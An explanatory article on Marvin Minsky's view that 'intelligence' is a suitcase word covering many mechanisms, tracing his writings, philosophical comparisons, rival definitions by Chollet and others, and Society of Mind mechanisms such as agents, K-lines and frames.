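# Intelligence as a suitcase word: Minsky's view that the word names many mechanisms and no single faculty

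## What a suitcase word is

A suitcase word is a single word that people use for many different mental processes, usually without noticing. The term comes from Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence. His main example was "consciousness", but he also considered "memory", "learning", "emotion", "love" and "intelligence" to be suitcase words.

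Minsky took his doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1954, having already built a simulator of a neural network, a set of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, co-founded its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1959, and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969. *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (MIT News, 2016) recounts that he saw the brain as a machine whose workings a computer could reproduce. Much of what he wanted to reproduce was basic, such as a two-year-old's knowledge that you can pull a thing with a string but cannot push it. The MIT Media Lab's project page *Society of Mind/The Emotion Machine*, named after his two best-known books on the mind, describes the theory behind this work, which is that thinking and learning come out of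 the interactions among many different kinds of brain mechanism.

It is hard to describe the mind as many mechanisms in ordinary vocabulary, because the ordinary words for the mind are singular nouns. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, an interview for the website Edge, Minsky (1998) said that his goal was "making machines that can think—by understanding how people think", and that old ideas about psychology stood in the way. He said that people put many processes they cannot yet explain into one word. Then, because they have one word, they treat what it names as a thing with no internal structure to analyse.

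A label for many unexplained processes is harmless, and often handy, unless someone believes it names something simple and so has no reason to look for parts. Minsky's example is "memory". As a student he read psychology books that tried to explain memory with rules resembling Newton's laws. By 1998 he presumed that people use hundreds of brain centres with different ways of representing things, some of which store information briefly and others for the long term. In this view, "memory" is a word we use "to describe, or rather to avoid describing" perhaps dozens of phenomena.

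A *faculty* is a supposed single power of the mind that produces a whole class of performances. For example, someone might attribute a person's recall of faces, telephone numbers and childhood holidays to a good memory. A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose interactions produce a particular performance. Minsky objects that people take a suitcase word to name a faculty, when it actually names a large number of mechanisms.

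He also offered an explanation for why people make this mistake so easily. Something can be hard to explain because it is elementary, as gravity seemed to be before Einstein, or because it is so much more complicated than anyone imagines that nobody knows where to begin. The two cases feel much the same to the person looking for an explanation. Minsky held that consciousness was the second case, and that the word covered perhaps 40 or 50 mechanisms. He thought philosophers who called consciousness irreducible were baffled by its complexity and took their bafflement as a sign that it was elementary.

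According to Minsky, looking inward does not correct the error, because people have almost no access to how they see or choose their words. In *Falling in Love*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) analysed the phrase "look at an object and see what it is". "Look at" leaves out the systems that choose how the eyes move. "Object" leaves out the work of dividing a scene into patches of colour and texture and assigning the patches to things. "See what it is" leaves out how a sight connects with things seen before. Minsky wrote that recognising a chair uses hundreds of parts of the brain, and that the person notices none of them at work.

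### Joan crosses the road

Minsky (2005) gives the fullest analysis of a suitcase word in *Consciousness*, another draft chapter of the same book. In it, Joan is partway across a street, on her way to deliver a report and thinking about what she will say at the meeting. She hears a sound, turns her head and sees a car coming fast. She is unsure whether to go on or turn back, but sprints across because she is uneasy about being late. Later she remembers her injured knee, realizes she could have died if it had failed, and wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

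Minsky used 27 headings to list what Joan did. He set aside the question of how conscious she was of doing it, though that seems a natural question to ask.

Some of them occurred at the moment of danger, when Joan reacted to the sound, identified it as a sound, classified it as a car's, and attended to certain things and not to others. A larger group concerned her choice. She imagined two or more possible futures, wavered between them, selected a way to choose among her options, and decided. She made a plan with several steps, expected certain conditions to follow, drew inferences, and changed the priority of some of her goals. Others involved her body and feelings. She was apprehensive about arriving late, she tried to describe the condition of her body, and large parts of her mental state changed. Throughout, she retrieved descriptions of earlier events, linked descriptions to one another,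 put things into words, and heard those words as a dialogue in her mind.

The remaining headings mostly concern Joan's thoughts about herself. She reconsidered her choice, reflected on what she had done, and then reflected on those reflections. She imagined what other people would think and judged whether she had acted well. To do this, she made and used models of herself, described her own mental condition, and thought of herself as an entity to whom all this had happened.

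Minsky called this only the start of a much longer list, and left readers to decide which items to count as aspects of consciousness. He did not much care about the exact contents. He gave the total as 40 or 50 in the interview, 27 in the draft, and "more than twenty" in the published book, *The Emotion Machine* (Minsky, 2006). When an imaginary student in the draft objects that each person might draw up a different list, Minsky agrees. His answer is consistent, because if the word names no one thing, no list of its contents can be the correct one.

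The philosopher Aaron Sloman, whom Minsky quotes with full agreement, offers a test for suitcase words, which is to ask how the thing the noun names works, how it evolved and what it is for. The answers will be different for perception, attention control and self-monitoring, so there is no answer for "consciousness" as such. Sloman contrasts this with magnetism or temperature, where it makes sense to look for one thing that the noun names.

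Joan's list has two limits as an argument. First, several of its 27 entries are suitcase words themselves, including "emotion", which Minsky says covers too wide a range of things. He could accept this, since he thought every item on the list still needed taking apart. The second and more serious limit is that the list names activities, and 27 activities do not have to come from 27 mechanisms. Minsky wrote that, given what we know about brains, it is "safer to guess" that different abilities rest on different machinery. That is a good guess for turning towards a noise and judging one's own conduct, but a weaker one for reconsideration, reflection and self-reflection, which might well be one process working on different material. Only evidence about how the activities come about can settle this.

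Minsky also imagines a "Holist" who objects that, after all the analysis, someone must still explain how the parts unite into a single stream. He replies with a theory of why consciousness seems like one thing. When a person runs into an obstacle, certain high-level processes tend to start up together. They draw on recent memories, run mostly one after another, and use symbolic or verbal descriptions as well as the person's models of herself. Suppose that the brain has a detector for this combination. If the detector proved useful, people would come to think that it detects a thing, and then that this thing causes the activities. The theory explains the illusion without a single faculty, but it also implies that the word "consciousness" tracks a real pattern in brain activity.

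Minsky mentions "intelligence" almost in passing in the chapter. Early on, an imagined "Logicist" demands a definition of consciousness before the discussion continues. Minsky refuses because strict definitions can make things worse until we are sure that our ideas are right. He says that people use the word "consciousness" for many types of process and for many purposes, and that the same is true of most everyday words about minds, such as "creativity" and "intelligence".

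Minsky thought suitcase words were almost indispensable for social and ethical matters, and in daily life they let people talk about one another without knowing what is inside anybody's head. But he thought it was a mistake for scientists to try to work out what such a word really means. He advised them to stop trying to define these words and to design machines that can do what minds do.

### Ambiguous, vague and family-resemblance words

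Suitcase words could easily be taken for examples of a kind of imprecision that philosophers already know well.

"Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats these as two separate words that happen to look and sound alike. Speakers notice this kind of ambiguity with a moment's thought when the meanings are far apart. Nobody supposes that rivers and lenders share a hidden essence, but people do suppose this about the different things a suitcase word names.

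Polysemy, in which one word has several related senses (Liu, 2025, *Polysemy and Philosophy*), comes closer. Minsky does sometimes treat "consciousness" this way. He distinguishes being conscious that you just smiled from being conscious of how you move your hands, and suspects that they share a name because both involve keeping track of what one has been doing. But his claim is about the processes behind whatever a word refers to, not about the word's meanings. "Memory" could have a single meaning even if dozens of mechanisms are behind what it refers to.

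The word "tall" is vague. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of a man 180 cm tall, for whom the question "is he tall?" has no absolute answer. The word leaves the threshold open, but everyone knows that the scale is height. Égré counts "intelligent" as vague in a more complicated way, since it leaves open both which qualities matter and how to combine them into one measure. So "intelligent" is probably both a vague word and a suitcase word, and making it precise would not stop it from being a suitcase word. A committee could list the qualities and weight each one to get a precise index of intelligence, without learning anything about what produces those qualities.

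The most tempting comparison is with the word "game". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and others have in common, and told his readers to look before assuming that there must be something. Chess can be won or lost, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it is not winning or losing. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and gait within a family. He also compared the concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres, not from a single fibre running its whole length.

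Minsky's view resembles Wittgenstein's view of "game", but the two are separable. People can see the features of games by looking, whereas the contents of a suitcase word are mostly hidden from the people who use it. One view could also be wrong while the other is right. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that Wittgenstein had not looked hard enough and, as Sandis recounts in *Family Games*, offered a definition of "game" with conditions that every game meets. If Suits succeeded, Wittgenstein lost his best example. A similar definition of "intelligence" would not undermine Minsky's view, as long as it said only what counts as intelligent and the mechanisms involved were still many and varied.

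"Aunt" is another kind of word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sense-general. It has one clear meaning but doesn't specify whether the aunt is a mother's sister or a father's sister. Minsky's opponents, who believe that intelligence is a single ability, can say that "intelligence" works the same way. The word would then name one real property without specifying which mechanisms give a person or a machine that property, and nothing in Joan's story rules this out.

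### One thing or many

*General intelligence* is the supposed ability that helps a person or system perform many kinds of task. Psychologists who believe in it point out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system with similarly broad ability, usually measured against what humans can do, though definitions vary widely. Researchers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many of the systems they now compare are *large language models*, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, chiefly by predicting what comes next. These models can answer questions, write programs and hold conversations.

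People often assume that intelligence is something these systems have more or less of. They ask how intelligent a model is, or how far it is from general intelligence. If "intelligence" names one ability, those are sensible questions about quantity, though perhaps hard to answer. If Minsky was right about the word, they may be more like asking how conscious Joan was when she ran. We therefore need to find out whether "intelligence" names any one thing and, if it doesn't, how much of the talk about general intelligence still makes sense.

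## What Minsky said about the word "intelligence"

Minsky mentions intelligence only briefly in the chapter about Joan, but he had been writing about the word since the 1950s. He was one of the main organisers of the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that launched artificial intelligence as a field. He did not want to define "intelligence", and he discussed his reasons several times over the next fifty years.

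### From Teddington to *The Emotion Machine*

In 1958 Minsky gave a paper on heuristic programming at a symposium in Teddington. A *heuristic* is a method or trick that makes problem-solving more efficient, even if it sometimes fails. Minsky held that a person's judgement that a machine is intelligent reflects how much that person understands about the machine. For example, a visitor may see thought in a program that its author sees as only a list of instructions.

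Alan Turing had made much the same point ten years earlier in a report for the National Physical Laboratory, which hosted the Teddington symposium. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Once we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore judge the same object differently. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing also declined to define "think". He argued that if ordinary usage settled the word's meaning, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a human being.

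In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky surveyed the young field under five headings: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Near the end he remarked that he had not yet discussed anything he could isolate as intelligence. He asked whether something was missing, and thought not. He expected people to build programs of great problem-solving ability from complex combinations of heuristic devices, and wrote that "in no one of these will we find the seat of intelligence". He thought that what intelligence "really is" was more a question of aesthetics, or of our sense of dignity, than a technical one. He considered the word little more than a label for things people or machines do that we "respect, but do not understand".

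He compared this with what mathematicians mean by depth. Once someone really understands a proof, the theorem tends to look trivial, though they may still wonder how anybody found it. He also said that a programmer looking inside a program sees high-level routines that only determine which subroutine runs next, and that the subroutines that do the work are loops of trivial operations. He thought the intelligence in such a system was as hard to grasp as the meaning of a common word repeated aloud too many times. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that Minsky's paper foreshadows many of today's debates about the nature of intelligence.

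By 1968 Minsky had defined AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, according to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Under this definition, researchers could choose a task, such as playing chess, without deciding what intelligence is or whether a machine that plays chess has any.

In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky took a similar view of creativity, denying that creative thought differs substantially from ordinary thought. He attributed the apparent difference to the critic's mind rather than the artist's, because the less a critic understands an artist's mind, the more creative the work seems. People are also more likely to notice where ideas come from when somebody else has them. They take their own everyday ideas for granted, although they know just as little about how they get them.

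Minsky's best-known statement about the word is *7.1 Intelligence*, a one-page section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). It is a dialogue with an imaginary critic, who first asks how we can be sure that plants, stones and storms are not intelligent in ways we have not conceived. Minsky replies that one word should not cover different things unless they are alike in some important way, and that plants and streams do not seem good at solving the relevant kinds of problem. When the critic asks for a precise definition, Minsky says that an author should use words as other people do, and that in his book "intelligence" means what people usually mean by it, "the ability to solve hard problems".

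The critic then asks what makes a problem hard, pointing out that the pyramids took a lot of human intelligence but coral animals build on a larger scale. Minsky answers that the animals do not solve the problem. No bird discovers how to fly and no beaver works out how to make a dam, because each one uses a procedure already present in the brain its genes built. The critic replies that evolution must then be intelligent, since it found those procedures. Minsky disagrees because people also use "intelligence" to emphasise speed and efficiency, and evolution is very slow.

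Minsky then stops defending the ordinary meaning. He says it is unwise to treat an old, vague word as if it must name something definite, and better to explain how people use it. In his view, our minds contain processes that let us solve problems we consider difficult, and we call the ones that still puzzle us "intelligence". He thinks the word's meaning should keep changing as psychology advances, although this is an obvious objection to his definition. He compares the concept to a stage magician's trick, and to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear once somebody discovers them.

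The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* describes "intelligence" as a term that people often use to express the myth that some single entity or element accounts for how well a person reasons. Minsky preferred to apply the word to all the mental skills that we admire at a given moment but don't yet understand. The entry for "artificial intelligence" also differs slightly from the 1968 definition, because it defines the field by what people *consider* to require intelligence and no longer by what really requires it.

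Minsky had another reason for refusing to give the Logicist a definition of consciousness in the 2005 draft. Anyone who demands a definition at the outset assumes that the word already has a clear and definite meaning. The same reason applies to "intelligence".

### Four claims

These passages contain at least four claims, which Minsky rarely separated:

- Many different mechanisms do the work that people credit to intelligence.
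- People use the word for mental abilities that they admire and do not yet understand.
- Defining intelligence too early misleads research.
- No single principle will explain intelligence.

They sound like parts of one position, but it is possible to accept any one of them and reject the rest.

Many people have believed that intelligence involves many mechanisms and still defined the word. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. In one of them, the psychologist Anne Anastasi called intelligence a composite of several functions rather than a single ability, and defined it as the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also denies that general intelligence is a unified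 capacity, and defines it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments.

Turing's 1948 remark is about observers, and it would hold however many mechanisms there are. Someone who thought the brain ran on one undiscovered mechanism could agree that we call its products intelligent because we have not discovered the mechanism.

Someone could also reasonably think that intelligence is one thing and still put off defining it. Sloman gave temperature as an example of a noun that does name one thing, and people built thermometers and learned a good deal from them long before physicists could say what temperature was.

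The two claims that are easiest to confuse are that intelligence involves many mechanisms and that no single principle explains it. One principle can produce many mechanisms, as natural selection produced hearts, wings and kidneys, which work in quite different ways. It can also take more than one principle to explain a single mechanism. Explaining a steam engine, for example, takes both mechanics and a theory of heat.

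So evidence for one of the four claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, if neuroscientists counted 400 mechanisms in the brain, that would not establish what people mean by "intelligence" or whether AI researchers should define it.

### Hard problems and unexplained processes

On a single page of Section 7.1, Minsky describes intelligence both as the ability to solve hard problems and as whichever of our problem-solving processes we do not yet understand. Legg and Hutter list only the first as his definition, which makes him look much more conventional than he was.

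The two accounts would agree if a problem always stopped being hard once people understood how to solve it. That can happen with a riddle, but Minsky's 1961 discussion of chess shows that a problem can stay hard even when people fully understand a method for solving it. A program that tries every possible line of play is easy to write and understand, but it is useless because searching all the paths through the game involves about 10^120 choices of move.

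The accounts also differ on machines. A program that proves difficult theorems by a method its author fully understands can solve hard problems, but it contains no process its author does not understand.

Minsky's replies to the critic support the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". He says that beavers are not intelligent, because they do not work out their dams for themselves, and that evolution is not intelligent, because it is slow. Both reasons concern how the solution comes about, not how well we understand beavers or evolution. If the word meant "what we don't yet understand", he could have simply replied that biologists understand natural selection fairly well.

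On the most charitable reading, the two accounts serve different purposes. "The ability to solve hard problems" describes what people apply the word to, while "what we don't yet understand" is meant to explain why they think it names a special power. Minsky put quotation marks around "definition" when he discussed his formula, and he had just said that explaining how people use such a word is better than trying to say what it means. On this reading, the formula is a hypothesis about how people use the word, and it could be false.

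Some evidence supports Minsky's hypothesis. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. This reaction is now called the AI effect. Minsky's hypothesis easily explains it, since checkers seemed to take intelligence until somebody could say exactly how a machine plays it.

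Chollet has a different explanation. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other skills. The inference fails for a chess program, because the intelligence that went into it belonged to the researchers who created it. On Chollet's account, the critics could have been right that the program's skill at checkers was poor evidence of any wider ability, and their judgment need not have come from a lost sense of mystery.

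Telling these explanations apart would require unusual cases, such as a system that nobody understands and that does one impressive thing, and another that engineers understand completely and that picks up new skills very quickly. Minsky's formula predicts that people will call only the first system intelligent, while Chollet's explanation predicts the reverse.

The mathematician Terence Tao came close to discussing such a case in a post of December 2025. He proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by rather ad hoc means, and said that AI tools were acquiring it. He compared the resulting disappointment to the way awe at a magic trick can fade once one learns how it was done. Minsky used the same image, and it fits his hypothesis. But Tao allowed that some of these ad hoc methods may be uninterpretable, and he still did not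 count them as true intelligence, so he withheld the word even where nobody had explained the method. This is only one person's usage. Minsky's hypothesis is about how people use the word, and a poll would be a good way to find that out, though Turing was right that a poll cannot tell us whether machines think.

People don't call a process intelligent just because they don't understand it. Those who have no idea how digestion works do not call it intelligent. They also have to admire the performance, as Minsky said in 1961 and again in the glossary, although the formula in section 7.1 leaves this out. The *Glossary and Bibliography* describes common sense as more complex than many of the intellectual accomplishments that attract more respect. An expert often knows a great deal but represents that knowledge in only a few ways, whereas common sense takes many kinds of representation and a larger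 range of skills. *30.8 Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a later section of *The Society of Mind*, notes that people appreciate plays and symphonies but rarely notice how remarkable it is to get through a lifetime without putting a fork in one's eye or leaving by the window.

The abilities that Minsky thought most needed explaining are ones that people seldom praise as intelligent. If he was right, the way people use the word shows more about what they admire than about what they do not understand.

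### A mind that we fully understood

Minsky accepted that if "intelligence" names only what we do not understand, a complete science of the mind would leave no intelligence in the world. In 1961 he warned readers not to conclude that computers cannot think just because nobody can find the intelligence inside them. He wrote that the same might be true of people, and that when we finally understand the structure and program of a human being, our feelings of mystery and self-approval may weaken. By 1986 he thought the concept of intelligence ought to disappear, as the unexplored regions of Africa had.

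This is a good answer to the fear that explaining a mind would diminish it. Mapping a river does not make it disappear, and a theory of how Einstein's mind worked would not change his physics. Joan could still plan and reconsider after someone had explained how she does it.

The comparison with "unexplored" works less well as an account of the word "intelligence". "Unexplored" describes a relation between a place and certain people, and the regions that Europeans called unexplored were well known to the people who lived there. If "intelligent" worked the same way, a program could be intelligent for its users and not for its engineers. Both groups would be right and would have nothing to argue about, but people do argue about such cases, and they think they are arguing about the program.

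People also use the word to make comparisons, and they would still need to do so if a complete science of the mind removed the mystery. Some people would still solve in a minute a problem that others could not solve at all. We would keep using "intelligence", in the sense of the ability to solve hard problems, to describe that difference.

People can also admire something after they understand how it works. Tao noted that awe at a trick may turn into technical respect, and mathematicians still call some theorems deep long after they understand the proofs.

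Minsky kept using the word in its ordinary sense. In the 1982 essay he calls the ability to compose good questions a requisite of intelligence. In *30.8 Intelligence and Resourcefulness* he writes that the power of intelligence comes from our vast diversity and not from any single, perfect principle. If "intelligence" meant "the skills we don't yet understand", he would be explaining something that is unexplained by definition. The formula therefore fails as a definition. It works better as a partial explanation of why the word sounds like the name of a hidden power, and Minsky's wider view depends only on that explanation.

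### Whether to define intelligence first

Chollet makes a practical case for defining intelligence. He says that stated goals and shared measures are among the strongest drivers of scientific progress. AI has done well at narrow tasks, and he suggests this may be because researchers could state the goal precisely and measure their progress only on those tasks. Dictionary definitions do not help, because researchers cannot measure anything with them. When researchers decline to define the word, they fall back on unstated assumptions, which are harder to criticise. Chollet thinks this explains their long fascination with beating people at board games and video games.

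Chollet connects these habits with Minsky. A task that would require intelligence in a person may not require any in a machine. A field that follows Minsky's 1968 definition can therefore succeed at one task after another without building anything intelligent, and Chollet thinks this happened in AI.

This is a strong objection to the 1968 definition, but it is less fair to Minsky, whom Chollet presents as the most prominent advocate of the mind as a large collection of relatively static programs. Learning was one of the five headings of the 1961 survey, where Minsky also wrote that a successful heuristic program must work well on a variety of problems. In the 1982 essay he guessed that great creative people differ from others because they have found better ways to learn. He imagined a child filling a pail with sand who happens to become interested in how the pail-filling improves. Such a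 child might learn to learn better, and each improvement would make the next one easier, so that a small early difference would become enormous. This is close to Chollet's own definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

Minsky advised designing machines instead of defining words, and in a 1998 interview with Edge he said that the first priority should be to understand what makes human thought so *resourceful*. By this he meant having several ways to do a thing and switching when one fails. An animal with only one way of doing something dies if it ends up in the wrong environment, whereas people rarely get completely stuck. "Resourceful" is arguably a suitcase word too, but one could test for it by blocking a system's usual method and seeing whether it finds another.

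Designers also need to know when a design works. For individual problems, Minsky had an answer, since his 1961 survey dealt mostly with *well-defined* problems, which come with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. So he was willing to define problems exactly without defining intelligence. But a researcher who has solved a hundred well-defined problems still cannot tell how much general ability the solutions amount to. Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence largely to answer that question.

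Whether an early definition does harm depends on what kind it is. Legg and Hutter's collection includes one from the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who helped to devise the first practical intelligence test. He said that there is a fundamental faculty in intelligence, judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative". Minsky's warning applies fully to this definition, because it gives four names for a power but doesn't explain how that power works, and readers may well go looking for it.

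Minsky's argument has much less force against definitions that state only what counts as success. Legg and Hutter think it is too pessimistic to say that nobody can fully define intelligence, because the definitions they collected have so much in common. Most describe a property that an individual has when it interacts with its surroundings, that helps it reach goals, and that depends on how well it adapts to different goals and surroundings. They combine these features into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Minsky could correctly reply that this agreement shows how people use the word, not what goes on in a mind. But that is no objection to the definition, since people can adopt it without believing that intelligence is a single faculty.

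Definitions of success can still mislead researchers who optimise for them too narrowly. Chollet himself notes that they tend to take shortcuts on everything their metric leaves out. Winning entries in machine-learning competitions, for example, are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the competition. The history of the thermometer suggests that a field can manage for a long time without a settled definition if it keeps improving its measure. AI probably needs a measure it can keep improving more than it needs agreement on the word "intelligence". On this view, most of what Chollet wants is justified, and Minsky's warning applies only to definitions that claim to name what is inside an intelligent system.

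### No single principle

Minsky's doubts about a single principle began with particular methods, such as *hill-climbing*, in which a program makes small changes and keeps those that improve its results, like someone going uphill in the dark. The program can get stuck on a minor peak, but in 1961 Minsky thought that finding any significant peak at all was a worse difficulty for really hard problems. Small changes often make no difference to the result, so the program wanders and learns nothing. He doubted that any one simple mechanism of this sort would lead to an efficient and general problem-solver, and thought an intelligent machine would probably need a variety of mechanisms.

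He was blunter about planning, writing that all "simple, unitary" notions of how to build an intelligent machine would fail at some modest level of difficulty. His supporting example was a problem that takes 20 steps to solve and offers 10 options at each step. An undivided search may have to try 10^20 sequences. If the program can find four intermediate goals, it faces five searches of four steps each, with at most 10^4 sequences per search and 50,000 in total.

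The arithmetic is strong evidence that a problem-solver needs some way to break problems up, but it doesn't show where that ability comes from. A programmer might supply it as a separate mechanism, as Minsky expected, or a machine might acquire it through the same general learning method that gave it its other abilities.

The same gap appears in the 2005 draft, where Minsky asks how one principle, power or force could endow us with everything that people credit to consciousness, and answers that it can't. In one sense a single process did, because natural selection built the brain. Minsky knew this, and in section 7.1 he credits evolution with the solutions that birds and beavers exploit. His claim is convincing if it means that a mind's mechanisms don't all work on the same principle, but much less secure if it means that no single process could have produced them. A machine that gained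 all its abilities through one learning method would refute the claim about origins, and it might still contain hundreds of different mechanisms.

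## The mechanisms Minsky put in place of intelligence

Minsky replaced the idea of a single faculty of intelligence with a theory of how a mind made of many unintelligent parts could solve hard problems. He set out most of it in *The Society of Mind* and revised it in *The Emotion Machine*.

The theory grew out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. At first it could add a cube to a tower only if the cube stood by itself, in good light and without shadows. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, a funding request to the US defence department's research agency, reports that the machine could later look at a pile of blocks that partly hid one another, take the pile apart and rebuild it in mirror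 image.

In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) quotes Minsky as recalling that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. (Push Singh was a doctoral student at MIT who worked with Minsky, so he is a well-informed but sympathetic source.) Minsky concluded that only a society of different processes would be enough. The laboratory work showed that this robot needed many methods, but Minsky was inferring that a human mind needs them for the same reason, and he did so when every available method of computer vision was weak.

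### Builder

In *The World of Blocks*, part of the first chapter of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky imagines a child building a tower. An *agent* called Builder is in control. Minsky's agents are parts of a mind, each simple enough to understand and none of them intelligent. They have little to do with today's "AI agents", which are whole systems that carry out tasks.

Builder does little except turn on other agents, including Add, which puts one more block on the tower. That is still too much for one simple agent, so Add turns on agents such as Find and Get, and these depend on others that see, grasp and move. Even these smaller jobs get complicated, because Find must not pick a block that is holding up the tower, and Move must guide the hand without hitting the tower or the child's face.

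Minsky's rule was that whenever an agent would have to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of agents that do simpler things. Without this rule, the theory would end up like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that turned out to have a person inside. Philosophers call such an inner person a *homunculus*. It explains nothing, because the theorist would still have to explain how that person thinks.

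Minsky then asks where Builder's knowledge of how to build is, given that none of its parts has any. He answers by introducing the term *agency*, meaning a group of agents considered as a unit, by what it can accomplish. To someone watching from outside, Builder knows how to make towers, though someone looking inside would find only switches that turn one another on and off. Similarly, a driver treats a steering wheel as a thing that turns the car, while a mechanic treats it as one part that turns a shaft that turns a gear.

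This answers the complaint that a mind made of mindless parts could not know anything. But the explanation is only as good as its account of the lowest-level parts, and Minsky did not break Builder down that far. "See" and "Move" named problems that researchers were still working on in 1986. Builder shows what an explanation of tower-building would look like, but leaves much of it unfinished.

### Goals, memories and expectations

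An agency needs some representation of its goal to do anything useful. For this, Minsky proposed the *difference-engine*, which contains a description of a desired state, detects how the present state differs from it, and turns on methods that reduce the differences. He took the idea from the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon.

Minsky worked through one of that program's proofs in his 1961 survey. The program has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It compares the two expressions and finds S on the wrong side of "and". It looks up this kind of difference in a table, which lists a rule for swapping the two sides. It then finds "implies" where the goal has "or", and the table lists a rule that turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Only the order of P and Q is still wrong, so the program swaps them to complete the proof.

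None of the steps requires insight, but making the table does, because it must list a useful method for each kind of difference. A programmer must write the table or the machine must learn it. Minsky saw that the program's success would depend on how specific the table was. He valued difference-engines partly because they let him talk about goals without mentioning anyone who has them, since a goal is just a description of the end state stored in the machine.

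A *K-line* is Minsky's proposal for one kind of memory. When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches to the agents that were active at the time, and turning it on later makes those agents active again. As Singh explains, this brings back the answer and can also restore the false starts and surprises along the way, which may be more useful for the next problem.

A *frame* is a representation with slots, most of which already contain a default assumption. Minsky (2005), in *Resourcefulness*, gives the example of walking into a room. Before looking around, a person assumes that the room has four walls. When the person turns and one wall goes out of sight, it does not seem to have vanished, because the frame for a box-shaped room still has a place for it. A chair by the north wall also keeps its place in the frame when nobody is looking at it, so the person does not have to recognise everything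 again after each movement. However, relying on the frame can cause an accident if somebody has moved the chair.

### Dividing a problem

Minsky's arithmetic for a 20-step search shows why such parts need organising. Four intermediate goals cut the 10^20 trials of a blind search to 50,000. Minsky also calculated that a planner could come up with a million useless plans before finding a good one and still be billions of times faster than the blind search.

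The figure of 50,000 assumes that the goals are evenly spaced. If all four fell within the first four steps, searching the remaining 16 steps could take 10^16 trials. A problem-solver therefore needs a way to choose good goals. Minsky expected this to take several kinds of "administration", including estimating how hard each smaller problem is and how much solving it would help, and matching methods to problems.

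Minsky could also point to an experiment that had gone badly, in which a researcher named Friedberg wrote a program that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a program at random and ran it. If that program succeeded, each of its instructions became more likely to appear in the same place again. The system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Later changes improved it, but only to slightly worse than chance.

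Minsky blamed the way the program assigned credit. Instructions work in groups, and rewarding them one at a time does not preserve the groups. The later experiments had some real success only when the researchers broke a problem into parts and solved them in order, and that success did not involve the reward mechanism.

The experiment is good evidence against rewarding tiny parts separately, and it adds to Minsky's case against simple, unitary schemes. But it does not rule out a single learning method that assigns credit better, as the methods that train modern neural networks do.

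### How the parts use and control one another

The mechanisms Minsky described differ in kind, but much of *The Society of Mind* is about how they affect one another and how those relations change as a child grows. Chollet's description of Minsky's model of the mind as a large collection of relatively static programs makes it easy to picture them as unrelated tricks.

The *Glossary and Bibliography* lists *exploitation*, in which one agency uses another without representing how it works, as the most common relationship among agencies. MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides on the theory, gives the example of a professor who is trying to work but is getting sleepy. The agency for work cannot switch off sleep directly, so it uses anger, which can. A fantasy, such as a rival solving the problem first, provokes the anger. The route is indirect because a mind that could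 switch off sleep or hunger directly would be in danger of doing so.

Other agents prevent actions or thoughts. A *suppressor* blocks an action when the person is about to take it. *Suppressors* explains that this is inefficient because the person has already reached a bad state and must go back. A *censor* acts earlier, on the states of mind that usually come before the bad idea, and redirects thought without a pause. However, according to *Censors*, it has more to detect, because many more routes lead to a bad idea from further back. In *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, from *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky suggests that censors may be one reason experts are fast, since the wrong moves never occur to them.

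Minsky thought that this "negative expertise", or knowledge of what not to do, might be most of what people know. Hardly anyone would notice it, because it produces no visible behaviour. *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (Minsky, 1981) connects it with humour, including nonsense that Freud's theory of jokes did not explain well. On this account, a joke can teach someone to recognise a faulty line of thought. The idea is attractive but hard to test, because such knowledge is invisible.

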